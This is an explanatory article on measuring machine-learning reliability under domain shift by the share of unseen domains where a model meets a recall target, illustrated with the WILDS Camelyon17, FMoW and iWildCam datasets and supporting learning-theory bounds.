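# Measuring reliability under domain shift by the share of unseen domains that meet a recall target

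## Domains, recall and the three WILDS datasets

Machine-learning models are usually trained on data from a few places and then used in many others. A hospital group might train a tumour detector on tissue slides from three hospitals and install it in thirty. Ecologists train species classifiers on photos from existing camera traps, which are fixed cameras in the wild triggered by heat or motion, and then use them on photos from cameras installed later. Equipment, lighting, patients and wildlife differ from place to place, so a model that performs well where it was trained can perform badly elsewhere.

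An average score over the new places does not show how many of them the model works in. A model with an average accuracy of 90% across ten hospitals of equal size could score 90% in all ten, or 95% in nine and 45% in the tenth, which for a yes-or-no question is worse than tossing a coin. Setting a level of performance and calculating the share of new places where the model reaches it would expose the failure in the tenth hospital. When the level is set for recall (the fraction of true cases of a label that the model finds), the result is the share of unseen domains that meet a recall target. The literature has no settled name for this measure.

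### Domains and the shifts between them

A *domain* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one patient, one camera location, or one region in one year. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, the paper that introduced a collection of test datasets of that name, write $P_d$ for the distribution of domain $d$ over inputs $x$ (a photo, a tissue image) and correct labels $y$ (a species, "tumour"). Training data and test data are then two mixtures of domains:

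$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d,$$

where $q_d$ is the proportion of the data that comes from domain $d$. A *domain shift* is a difference between the two mixtures. Each $P_d$ is fixed, so strictly a hospital that replaces its scanner becomes a new domain.

At the extreme, the training data contains nothing from a test domain. *Domain generalization* means training on some domains to do well on unseen ones. *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* (Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns from hospitals in continental Europe and must then work in a hospital in the United States. A domain can also be a single patient, as in the leading example of *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025), where each patient has records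 from several visits or scans and the diagnosis system has to work for patients it has no data on.

Someone has to choose how to divide the data into domains. Tissue slides vary with the patients, the stain and the imaging equipment, and Föll and colleagues point out that these differences need not match the divisions between hospitals. The choice affects any measure that counts domains, because the same predictions can meet the recall target for one share of hospitals and a different share of scanners.

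Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools the training data without regard to domain and looks for the model with the lowest average loss, a number that grows as an answer gets worse. A hospital with 10,000 images therefore counts a hundred times as much as a hospital with 100, and a model can lower its average loss by improving a little at the large hospital while getting much worse at the small one. ERM remains the standard approach on the *get started* page of the WILDS software documentation, and it is the baseline researchers compare other methods against.

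### Accuracy, recall, precision and F1

*Accuracy* is the fraction of all cases that a model labels correctly. A label's *recall* is the fraction of cases truly having that label that the model labels correctly. Its *precision* is the fraction of the model's uses of that label that are correct.

Suppose a camera trap takes 1,000 photos, of which 950 are empty and 50 show an animal. A model that labels every photo "empty" has 95% accuracy, but its recall for animals is zero because it misses all 50. An ecologist therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model finds any animals.

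A model can get high recall for a single label just as easily, by always predicting that label. A model that always answers "animal" has 100% recall for animals, but 5% precision and zero recall for empty photos. Requiring high recall on every label rules out both models. Tsibulsky and colleagues argue for this requirement using the example of medicine, where low recall for a disease means missed diagnoses, which good results on healthy patients do not offset.

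Recall also has an advantage over accuracy for comparing domains. It is calculated only from cases that have a given label, so a change in how common that label is does not by itself change recall, but it can change accuracy. For example, the accuracy of the model that always predicts "empty" falls from 95% to 50% at a camera where half the photos show animals, while its recall for animals is zero at both cameras.

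The *F1 score* for a label is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either is low. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. For the always-"empty" model, F1 is 97.4% for "empty" and, by the usual convention, zero for "animal", so macro F1 is 48.7%. This reflects the model's failure much better than its 95% accuracy does, but macro F1 still combines missed animals and false alarms in one number.

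### The WILDS benchmark

Koh and colleagues adapted ten existing datasets for WILDS, with inputs ranging from satellite images to molecules and computer code. They worked with specialists in each field and looked for shifts that arise in real use. They also wanted training data from several domains, with the domain recorded for each example, so that a training method could learn from the differences between domains. They included only shifts that caused a large drop in score, which excluded some real shifts, including several in Amazon and Yelp reviews, where scores fell only modestly. Failure rates on WILDS therefore do not estimate how often models fail on new domains in general.

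The datasets fall under two settings, and some combine both. In domain generalization, no test domain appears in the training data, and the usual aim is a low average error. In subpopulation shift, every test group appears in the training data, but in different proportions, and the usual aim is a low error on the worst-performing group.

CivilComments, a dataset of known groups, already has a score based on recall. The task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Koh and colleagues take the comments that mention each of eight demographic identities, compute the recall for "toxic" and for "not toxic" within each, and report the lowest of the sixteen recalls. Their ERM model had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a lowest recall of 56.0%. They split by label because two groups could have equal accuracy even if the model wrongly flagged harmless comments in one and missed toxic comments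 in the other.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second version of the benchmark, which adds unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets. The labelled data and official scores are unchanged, so results from the two versions are directly comparable.

Three image datasets matter most for counting domains. The last column of the table gives the original ERM baselines from Koh and colleagues, who used networks that were standard at the time. Current models may do better.

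| Dataset | Task | Labelled images | All domains | Official test domains | Official score | ERM baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour | 455,954 | 5 hospitals | 1 hospital | Average accuracy | 70.3% |
| FMoW | Building or land use, 62 categories | 141,696 | 16 years × 5 regions | 2 years × 5 regions | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% |
| iWildCam | Animal species or "empty", 182 labels | 203,029 | 323 cameras | 48 cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0% |

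### Camelyon17: one test hospital

Each input in Camelyon17 is a 96-by-96-pixel image of lymph-node tissue from a patient whose breast cancer may have spread. The model must decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. The images come from 50 slides, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. Three hospitals supply the training data. The fourth supplies the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model by their accuracy. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth as the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive.

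In the WILDS paper, ERM models reached 93.2% accuracy on new images from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. Moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the test images were not simply harder.

Two hospitals unseen in training gave results almost 15 points apart. Part of the gap arises because models were selected using the validation hospital, which raises the score there. Even so, Koh and colleagues conclude that testing at a single new hospital might be insufficient. Results at the test hospital also vary widely. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that, among a wide range of models trained on Camelyon17, those with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the unseen one. The WILDS documentation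 advises developers against relying on this dataset alone because test scores vary so much with the random starting point of training.

The official split can't usefully measure the share of hospitals that meet a recall target, because it has only one test hospital and the share is always either 0% or 100%. Adding the validation hospital would make two, but that hospital was already used to choose the model. Tsibulsky and colleagues changed the splits for their own experiments, which belong with the other benchmark results on models that give one answer.

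The official score is also not enough to determine whether the one hospital meets a recall target. Koh and colleagues balanced the data so that half the squares in each split contain tumour, which makes accuracy the mean of the two recalls. An accuracy of 70.3% could therefore come from 70.3% recall for both labels, or from 100% for healthy tissue and 40.6% for tumour.

### FMoW: five regions and two years

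FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, consists of satellite images from more than 200 countries. The model has to name the use of the building or land in the picture, for example a shopping mall, a road bridge or a school. A domain is a combination of a year and one of five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. (The overview in the WILDS paper gives 523,846 images, which is the size of the original collection. The official splits add up to the 141,696 that Sagawa and colleagues list.)

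The training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 onwards. Every region appears in all three sets, so at test time the period is new to the model but the regions are not. The fifth Camelyon17 hospital, by contrast, is absent from the training data. The official score is the lowest accuracy in any region, calculated with the test years pooled.

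That lowest figure was 32.3%, for Africa. The other four regions lay between 55.4% and 59.1%, and the average over all test images was 53.0%. On test images from the training years, the same models scored 69.1% in Africa, well above their results in Asia, Europe and the Americas, so the weakness appeared only when the period changed. Oceania had the fewest training images and the best results, so a shortage of training images does not explain the weakness in Africa. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period, and they note that its mix of labels is unusual, with fewer recreational facilities and many more single residential units. When they drew half of the training set from 2013 onwards, keeping its size the same, accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%.

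With five regions, the share that meets a target can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. Four of the five would have met an accuracy target of 50%. Splitting by year as well gives ten domains and steps of 10 points, but two years of the same region have much in common and are poor substitutes for two separate places. Measuring recall for each category takes even more data. If the 22,108 test images were spread evenly over ten domains and 62 categories, each category would have about 36 images in each domain. The actual spread is very uneven, with far fewer images from Africa and Oceania than from the other regions.

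### iWildCam: 48 test cameras

In iWildCam, the model labels each camera-trap photo with the animal it shows or as "empty", which is the correct label for about 35% of the photos. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned the 323 cameras to three sets: 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. The test cameras are therefore a fair sample of the collection, unlike a test hospital that the researchers chose for its unusual appearance. With 48 test cameras, a share of them can change only in steps of about 2 percentage points, which is fine enough to show the middle and spread of a distribution and its tail of bad locations.

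Koh and colleagues compute the official score, macro F1, over all 42,791 test photos together rather than for each camera. They use macro F1 because rare species are often the most important to conservation and would have little effect on average accuracy. The ERM baseline's score of 31.0%, compared with 47.0% on new photos from the training cameras, therefore measures performance across species, not how many cameras the model works at. Average accuracy was higher on the test cameras than on the validation cameras (71.6% against 62.7%), but macro F1 was lower (31.0% against 37.4%). Koh and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the proportion of empty photos, which was lower at the validation cameras, and partly to the species present in each set.

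Anyone who has a model's predictions can still sort them by camera and compute each camera's recall, because the WILDS software records the location of every photo.

Across the whole dataset, the number of photos per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. Recall for a species is undefined at a camera that never photographed it. At a camera with a single photo, the only defined recall is either 0% or 100%, which is one reason why scores for the worst location are unstable. Cameras also shoot in bursts, so 194 photos may come from far fewer animal visits. Some ecologists gave every photo in a burst the same species label, including frames taken after the animal had left. A model that correctly classifies such a frame as "empty" loses recall for the species, and this alone may put a 90% target out of reach at some cameras.

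### The 10th percentile in Amazon reviews

WILDS has one official score that describes the spread over many unseen domains. The task in its Amazon dataset is to predict the star rating of a product review, from one to five, using the review's text. Each reviewer is a domain. The test set holds 75 reviews from each of 1,334 reviewers, none of whom appears in the training data. Koh and colleagues rank these reviewers by the model's accuracy on their reviews and report the accuracy at the 10th percentile, a practice they took from research on models that run on many users' devices.

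The ERM model had an average accuracy of 71.9%. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, and the 10th percentile was 53.8%, so about 90% of reviewers got at least that. If the model were equally good for everyone, chance variation with 75 reviews each would have put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. The lower observed figure shows that some reviewers are harder for the model, whether because their habits differ from those in the training data or because their text reveals little about the rating. The 10th percentile gives the accuracy that 90% of domains reach, whereas with a recall target we choose the recall first and then measure the share of domains that reach it.

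## How the share of domains meeting a target is defined, and how it differs from averages and worst cases

Tsibulsky and colleagues define the measure in three steps: a loss for one domain, a pass or fail for that domain, and the probability of a fail across domains. Their definition covers *set-valued predictors*, which are models that can return more than one label. Such a model $h$ takes an input $X$, such as a tissue image, and returns a set of labels $h(X)$, which might be {tumour}, or {tumour, no tumour} if the image could be either. An ordinary classifier is the special case that always returns exactly one label.

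### From one domain to a share of domains

Let $e$ stand for a domain (the WILDS paper uses $d$) and $P_e$ for its distribution of inputs $X$ and correct labels $Y$. The miss rate for a label $y$ is the probability that the model's answer leaves out $y$ when $y$ is correct, which is one minus the recall for $y$. The *recall loss* is the highest miss rate over all labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recall}}(h,e)=\max_{y}\,P_e\left[\,y\notin h(X)\mid Y=y\,\right].$$

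The *min-recall* is the lowest recall over all labels in that domain, which equals one minus the recall loss. If a model correctly identifies 96% of the tumour images at a hospital and 88% of the healthy ones, its miss rates are 4% and 12%. The recall loss is the larger of these, 12%, so the min-recall is 88%.

The second step compares the recall loss with a tolerated miss rate $\gamma$. The recall target is $1-\gamma$, so a target of 90% means $\gamma=0.10$. An indicator equals 1 if the model fails in the domain and 0 if it succeeds:

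$$\mathbb{1}_{\gamma}(h,e)=\mathbb{1}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{recall}}(h,e)\geq\gamma\right].$$

With a target of 90%, the model fails at this hospital because of the healthy images, even though it finds tumours well.

For the third step, Tsibulsky and colleagues assume that the domains themselves are random draws from a *meta-distribution* $Q$. For a medical model, $Q$ could be a random choice among all the hospitals that might install it. The expected value of the indicator is then the probability that the model fails in a newly drawn domain:

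$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,\mathbb{1}_{\gamma}(h,e)=P_{e\sim Q}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{recall}}(h,e)\geq\gamma\right].$$

They look for a model that makes this probability as small as possible. The share of domains meeting the target is one minus the same probability. Nobody knows $Q$, so in practice researchers calculate the share from $m$ test domains $e_1,\dots,e_m$:

$$\hat{S}_{1-\gamma}(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{min-recall}(h,e_i)\geq 1-\gamma\right].$$

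The last two formulas treat one case differently. The formula for failure counts a miss rate of exactly $\gamma$ as a failure, whereas the result tables in the same paper count a recall of exactly 90% as a success. The formula for $\hat{S}$ follows the tables. The choice can matter when a label has few test cases. At a hospital with 100 tumour images, exactly ten misses is an ordinary outcome, and the hospital passes under one rule and fails under the other. (The paper also has one formula that divides the sum over domains by $N$, its symbol for the number of individual examples. Its later definition divides by the number of domains, as a share requires.)

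Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study nearly the same quantity, but with error rate instead of recall. Their *domain error* is the probability that a model's error rate in a random domain exceeds a threshold $\tau$, so a domain with an error rate of exactly $\tau$ passes. As with accuracy, a domain can pass even if the model misses most cases of a rare label.

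An older, related measure comes from federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model while each keeps its own data. *Towards Effective Device-Aware Federated Learning* (2019) counts the communication rounds needed for a certain percentage of devices to reach a target accuracy, such as 75% or 80%. This measure fixes both the percentage of devices and the target accuracy in advance, then measures the training effort needed to reach them.

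### Averages, worst cases and quantiles

The simplest alternative is the pooled average, which combines the test cases from all domains, so large domains dominate the result. Pooling can also hide failures that affect different labels in different domains. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of tumours and all healthy images at one hospital. At a second hospital of the same size, it identifies all tumours but only 60% of healthy images. The pooled recall is 80% for both labels, although min-recall is 60% at each hospital.

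The mean over domains averages the scores of the individual domains, so a small hospital counts as much as a large one. It can rank models differently from the pooled average. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report both for iWildCam in *Chaos Is a LADDER*. A variant of their method had higher pooled accuracy than a competing method (58.0% against 54.1%) but a lower mean over cameras (48.2% against 49.5%). The 1.3-point gap between the camera means is about as large as the variation between training runs, and these means cover only cameras with at least 50 photos.

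Either average can hide weak domains. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares fake-news detectors on Weibo21, a dataset of Chinese social-media posts in which each topic is a domain. Two detectors had almost the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their worst topics. A third averaged 88.65% but ranged from 75.00% on science to 97.37% on military news.

Worst-domain performance is a model's lowest score in any domain. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue against training for either average or worst-domain performance. A model with a good average can still do poorly in many domains. Training for the worst of all possible domains is impossible without assumptions about how domains may differ, since the training data covers only some of them. It also tends to sacrifice too much performance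 to guard against unlikely domains.

Eastwood and colleagues propose a goal between the two, based on *quantile risk*. Let $R_e(h)$ be the model's risk in domain $e$, meaning its average loss there. The quantile risk at level $\alpha$ is the lowest level $t$ that the risk stays within on at least a fraction $\alpha$ of domains:

$$q_\alpha(h)=\inf\left\{t:\,P_{e\sim Q}\left[R_e(h)\leq t\right]\geq\alpha\right\}.$$

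The $\alpha$-quantile of loss across domains is the median at $\alpha=0.5$ and the worst case at $\alpha=1$, ignoring domains with zero probability under $Q$. In finance, the same quantile of possible portfolio losses is called *value at risk*. The official Amazon score in WILDS is also a quantile, but of accuracy instead of loss.

The quantile and the share describe the same distribution along different axes. To see this, use the recall loss as the risk and define

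$$F(t)=P_{e\sim Q}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{recall}}(h,e)\leq t\right],$$

the fraction of domains in which the recall loss is at most $t$. On a graph of $F$, the horizontal axis shows the recall loss and the vertical axis shows the fraction of domains. To get the share, start at $\gamma$ on the horizontal axis and read the height of the curve, $F(\gamma)$. To get the quantile, start at $\alpha$ on the vertical axis and read across to the recall loss where the curve reaches that height.

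A requirement stated in one form therefore has an exact equivalent in the other:

$$F(\gamma)\geq\alpha\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q_\alpha(h)\leq\gamma.$$

For example, "at least 95% of hospitals have a min-recall of 90% or more" means the same as "the 95% quantile of the recall loss is at most 0.10". Both give the same pass or fail result, but the share measures how many domains meet the target, while the quantile measures how far the recall loss at the chosen level is from the 0.10 limit.

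### Ten hospitals and three models

This hypothetical example compares three models at ten hospitals of equal size, with a recall target of 0.90. At every hospital, recall is lowest for the disease, so recall for the disease equals the min-recall. Every hospital also has the same number of patients with the disease, so pooled recall for the disease equals the mean over hospitals.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
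|---|---|---|---|
| Min-recall by hospital | 0.91 in all ten | 0.99 in eight, 0.65 in two | 0.89 in all ten |
| Mean over hospitals | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.890 |
| Worst hospital | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Level that 80% of hospitals reach | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Level that 90% of hospitals reach | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Share meeting the 0.90 target | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The mean ranks the models B, A, C. The worst case ranks them A, C, B, and the share ranks them A, B, C. The quantile gives the same ranking as the mean if the chosen fraction of hospitals is 80%, and the same ranking as the worst case if it is 90%.

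Mean recall is a good basis for choosing a model if the only goal is to minimize the number of missed patients. If each hospital has 100 patients with the disease, model A misses 90 of the 1,000, model B misses 78 and model C misses 110, so B is the best choice and also has the highest mean recall, 0.922. However, the mean does not show that 70 of B's 78 misses occur at two hospitals, where more than a third of patients with the disease go undetected.

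*DGSAM* (2025), a paper on a training method for domain generalization, recommends reporting the variance or standard deviation across domains alongside the average. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.136 for B and zero for both A and C. The standard deviation therefore points to a problem with B, but it can't distinguish A, which is just above the target in every domain, from C, which is just below it.

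The share has the opposite weakness, because C's near miss counts as total failure. C's recall is only two percentage points lower than A's, yet its share is 0% and A's is 100%. This makes sense if the target is a real requirement, such as the minimum recall hospitals require before installing a model. If 0.90 is a convenient round number, the gap between 0% and 100% greatly exaggerates the difference between the two models.

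The share also doesn't measure how badly a model fails. If B's recall at its two weak hospitals fell from 0.65 to 0.05, the share would stay at 80%, while the mean would fall to 0.802. The *superquantile*, the average loss over the worst-performing fraction of domains, can add this information. If loss is one minus recall, the superquantile for the worst 20% of hospitals would rise from 0.35 to 0.95. *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2020) uses the superquantile to train models that also work on unusual devices.

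The worst case responds to such a fall, but it depends on a single domain. B's worst score would be 0.65 whether it failed at one hospital or at all ten. If A's recall dropped to 0.60 at one hospital, the worst case would rank A below B, although A would meet the target at nine hospitals and B at only eight. Testing more domains can lower the worst score but can't raise it, so the lowest score among 48 cameras is not comparable with the lowest among five regions. When domains are small, one error can decide the worst score. Jiang and colleagues call the worst-camera accuracy in iWildCam "extremely brittle" for this reason, and they instead report the mean over the 35 cameras with at least 50 photos.

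The choice of measure can change rankings in real results too. Eastwood and colleagues trained a model on iWildCam to minimize its 75% quantile risk. This model had a lower mean loss over the test cameras than an ERM model (1.05 against 1.31) but a slightly higher loss at the worst camera (5.45 against 5.25). They conclude that reporting only the mean or only the worst case can mislead, and that the preferred measure depends on the application.

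### Choosing the target, labels, domains and weights

The recall target has a large effect on the share. In the ten-hospital example, a target of 0.89 gives A and C 100% and B 80%, so B comes last. At 0.92, A and C drop to 0% and B, still at 80%, comes first. Anyone who sets the target after seeing the results can therefore choose which comes first. Tsibulsky and colleagues let the model's users choose the target $\gamma$ to suit the task. They use 90% in their main experiments and also try 80% and 95%. Publishing the share at several targets, or the whole curve $F$, would let readers apply their own target and see whether many domains have recall just above or just below it.

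A domain passes only if every label meets the target, so the share depends on which labels are included. Suppose each label has a 95% chance of meeting the target in a given domain, independently of the others. With three labels, the domain passes about 86% of the time. With the 62 categories of FMoW, it passes about 4% of the time. Real labels are not independent, but shares based on three labels and on 62 still measure very different things. Tsibulsky and colleagues use only the three most common categories of FMoW and iWildCam, so their shares for those datasets don't measure recall for rare species or unusual buildings.

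Labels that are missing or rare in a domain also need a rule. Tsibulsky and colleagues discard the data for any label with fewer than 100 examples in a domain. This makes the remaining recalls more stable, but it can make the test easier in some domains. For example, if only one label remains at a camera, a model that gives every photo that label passes there. The number of labels tested in each domain should therefore be reported with the share.

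The meaning of the share depends on what counts as a domain. For Camelyon17, Tsibulsky and colleagues treat each patient, not each hospital, as a domain. A model could meet the target on a hospital's pooled images and still miss it for several of that hospital's patients. A hospital manager may care most about the pooled result, while a patient may care most about whether the model meets the target for individual patients.

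The domains in the test also need to represent those where people will use the model. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of training a model for the desired $\alpha$ on labeled data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals, then installing it in all US hospitals. Its risk should then stay within the estimated quantile risk in roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of them. They acknowledge that domains are rarely independent random draws in practice, since hospitals share funders and service providers, and that hospitals founded later could still cause problems. A share measured at a few hospitals that volunteered for a study is much weaker evidence about hospitals in general.

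Finally, someone has to decide whether all domains count equally. Equal weights suit the question of how many hospitals can rely on a model. To find out how many patients attend a hospital where the model meets the target, weight each hospital by its number of patients:

$$\hat{S}^{\,w}_{1-\gamma}(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\mathbb{1}\left[\text{min-recall}(h,e_i)\geq 1-\gamma\right],\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i=1.$$

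If B's two weak hospitals in the example treated half of all patients, B's share would be 80% with hospitals weighted equally and 50% with hospitals weighted by number of patients.

Researchers differ in whether they weight domains equally or by their amount of data. For GlobalWheat, a WILDS dataset for detecting wheat heads in photos of fields, Koh and colleagues average over photo sessions so that sessions with many images do not dominate. *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* reports means and percentiles that, in the same experiments, weight training devices by their amount of data but count test devices equally.

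### Reporting recall together with precision or answer size

A set-valued predictor that always returns every label always includes the correct one, so its recall is 100% in every domain and the share of domains meeting the target is 100%, whatever the target. But its answers are useless, so Tsibulsky and colleagues look for models that reach the recall target with the smallest possible sets.

The reported results for each model are the median min-recall over domains, the median over domains of the average set size, and the share of domains meeting the target. The set size has to be judged against the number of possible labels. An average of 1.8 would narrow the choice a great deal in a task with 182 labels, but in a task with two labels it means that at least 80% of answers are {tumour, no tumour} and leave the decision to a doctor. A small average can also be a bad sign, because a set-valued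 predictor may return empty sets, which always miss the correct label. The median can also hide large sets in some domains. A stricter measure would count a domain as a success only if the model met the recall target there and kept its average set size below a fixed limit.

For a model that gives one answer, the min-recall already penalizes some false alarms. In a yes-or-no task, every healthy patient the model wrongly labels as ill lowers the recall for "healthy". But when a disease is rare, a model can have high recall on both labels and still have very low precision. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the model's recall is 90% for both labels. It correctly flags 9 of the 10 ill patients and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 9 of its 108 alarms are correct, a precision of 8.3%.

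At a second hospital where half of the patients have the disease, the same two recalls would give a precision of 90%. Both hospitals would count as meeting the target, but doctors at the first would have to check twelve alarms to find one patient with the disease.

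## Mathematical results on generalizing to most unseen domains

Suppose a model reaches its recall target at all 20 hospitals that supplied its training data. Whether it also reaches the target at most other hospitals depends on how they compare with those 20. Most theorems on the subject assume that training domains and new domains are independent random draws from one meta-distribution $Q$.

Even then, a perfect record in the training domains can mislead, because training searches for a model with exactly such a record. If a developer fixed one model in advance and then visited 20 random hospitals, the share of successes would be an ordinary sample proportion. A training algorithm instead compares a vast number of candidates on the same 20 hospitals, and some of them may succeed there through patterns that hold nowhere else. A guarantee therefore has to cover all candidates at once. Let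 $\mathcal H$ be the class of models that training can choose from, and $e_1,\dots,e_k$ the training domains. *Uniform convergence* means that, for large enough $k$ and whatever $Q$ is, the inequality

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\left|\,P_{e\sim Q}\left[h\text{ fails in }e\right]-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb 1\left[h\text{ fails in }e_i\right]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every model's failure rate in the training domains is then within $\varepsilon$ of its failure rate in new ones.

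### Shattering domains instead of data points

Classical learning theory addresses the same question for single data points. A class of models *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of dividing the points into two groups, some model in the class outputs "yes" for one group and "no" for the other. Straight lines in a plane shatter the three corners of a triangle, because a line can separate any corner from the other two or leave all three on one side, but they can't shatter any set of four points. The size of the largest set that a class can shatter is its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is 3 for lines in a plane and $p+1$ for linear classifiers with $p$ features. A class with a small VC dimension can't fit arbitrary labels on a large set of points, so a good fit to many data points is evidence of a real pattern.

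Tsibulsky and colleagues replace data points with domains and count a failure to meet the recall target as a "yes". A class of models shatters three hospitals if, for each of their eight subsets, it contains a model that fails at exactly the hospitals in that subset. A model's success at hospitals A and B then gives no information about hospital C, because one model in the class succeeds at all three and another fails only at C.

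Their Theorem 3.4 shows that uniform convergence holds if and only if the VC dimension over domains is finite. If the dimension is $d$, the required number of training domains is of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 1,300 domains, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify.

If the dimension is infinite, no number $k$ of training domains is enough to guarantee that a model that succeeds in all of them will succeed in most new ones. The class shatters some set of $2k$ domains. Suppose $Q$ picks among them with equal probability. The training sample contains at most $k$ of them, and the class has a model that succeeds in every domain in the sample but fails in all the others, and therefore in at least half of new domains.

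This argument shows that such a model exists, but not that every algorithm would choose it. The same class contains a model that succeeds in all $2k$ domains. Dwork and colleagues describe an extreme case in which no two domains share any inputs. A learner that knows the possible domains in advance can then give the best answers in each one without any training domains, however large the dimension.

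### Linear models with one feature or more

Tsibulsky and colleagues work out the dimension for linear set-valued predictors, which use a separate linear rule for each label to decide whether to include it in the answer.

With a single feature, each rule is a cutoff, such as "include 'tumour' if the feature is below $a$". For rules of this form, the hardest domain in any set is the one that needs the highest cutoff to catch 90% of its tumours. A cutoff that reaches the target there reaches it in all the others. Rules of the form "above $a$" also have a hardest domain, so each label has at most two. A model that succeeds in the hardest domains for every label succeeds in the whole set. The class therefore can't shatter more than $2|\mathcal Y|$ domains, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of labels (Theorem 3.5), so the limit is four for a task with two labels.

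With two or more features, linear classifiers can shatter any number of domains (Theorem 3.6). The proof places all inputs on a circle, where a line through the centre selects half of the circle. Turning the line slides this half around like a window. To shatter $n$ domains, the proof lists all $2^n$ subsets of them. Each domain has most of the required recall in a middle stretch that the window always covers. The rest lies in tiny equal portions in narrow slots at both ends, one for each subset that includes the domain. Each time the window moves one slot, it loses the slot of one subset and gains the slot of the next. At every position, the domains in the current subset have a recall of exactly $1-\gamma$, and all the others fall slightly short. Each subset has a matching window position, so the class shatters all $n$ domains.

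These domains are very artificial. Within each one, the features carry no information about the label, and the model returns every label inside the window and none outside it. An ordinary classifier with two labels could not come close to a 90% recall target on these domains, because its two recalls would add up to 100%. The theorem still rules out uniform convergence for linear set-valued predictors without restrictions on the kinds of domain that can occur.

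### Gaussian domains and the number of domains they require

Tsibulsky and colleagues study the restriction that, within each domain, the features of cases with a given label follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The mean can differ freely between domains, but the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, must be the same in all domains up to a scale factor.

The proof turns each domain into a single point. Suppose the model includes label $y$ when $\theta^\top x>0$, and the features for that label in domain $e$ have mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $\sigma_e\Sigma$. The recall for $y$ is then

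$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu_e}{\sqrt{\sigma_e\,\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Let $c$ be the value at which $\Phi(c)=1-\gamma$, about 1.28 for a 90% target. The model meets the target for $y$ when

$$\theta^\top\mu_e-c\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}\,\sqrt{\sigma_e}\ \ge\ 0.$$

The left side is a weighted sum of $p+1$ numbers that describe the domain, $\sqrt{\sigma_e}$ and the $p$ entries of $\mu_e$, with weights that depend only on the model. So for one label, a linear model divides domains the way a linear classifier divides points with $p+1$ coordinates, and linear models can't shatter more than $p+1$ domains.

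Theorem 3.7 combines the labels by allowing each a failure rate of $\varepsilon/|\mathcal Y|$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every linear model that meets the target in all training domains fails in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new ones, provided that the number of training domains is of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal Y|^2\left(p+\log(|\mathcal Y|/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The image experiments in the same paper use ResNet-18, a standard image network whose last layer receives 512 features. With three labels and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the leading term is $9\times512/0.01$, or about 460,000 domains, ignoring constants. The experiments used 20 training domains each for Camelyon17 and FMoW, and 80 for iWildCam.

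Part of this gap comes from the method of proof. Uniform convergence covers models with any number of failures in training, but the theorem concerns only models with none. For these, standard learning theory gives a bound proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, which would reduce the leading term to $3\times512/0.1$, or about 15,000, before constants and a logarithmic factor. That is still far more than the 323 cameras in the whole iWildCam dataset.

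The calculation is too favourable in other respects. It treats the 512 features as fixed in advance, but Tsibulsky and colleagues adjusted the entire network on the training domains, and known bounds on the VC dimension of such networks grow with the number of weights, which is about 11 million in ResNet-18. The theorem also assumes that the developers know the exact recall in each training domain. An appendix to the paper drops this assumption, but the target in new domains is then slightly lower. If the target drops by 5 percentage points, each training domain needs on the order of 200,000 examples of every label, again ignoring constant factors. The largest training domains in the image experiments had 6,000 images.

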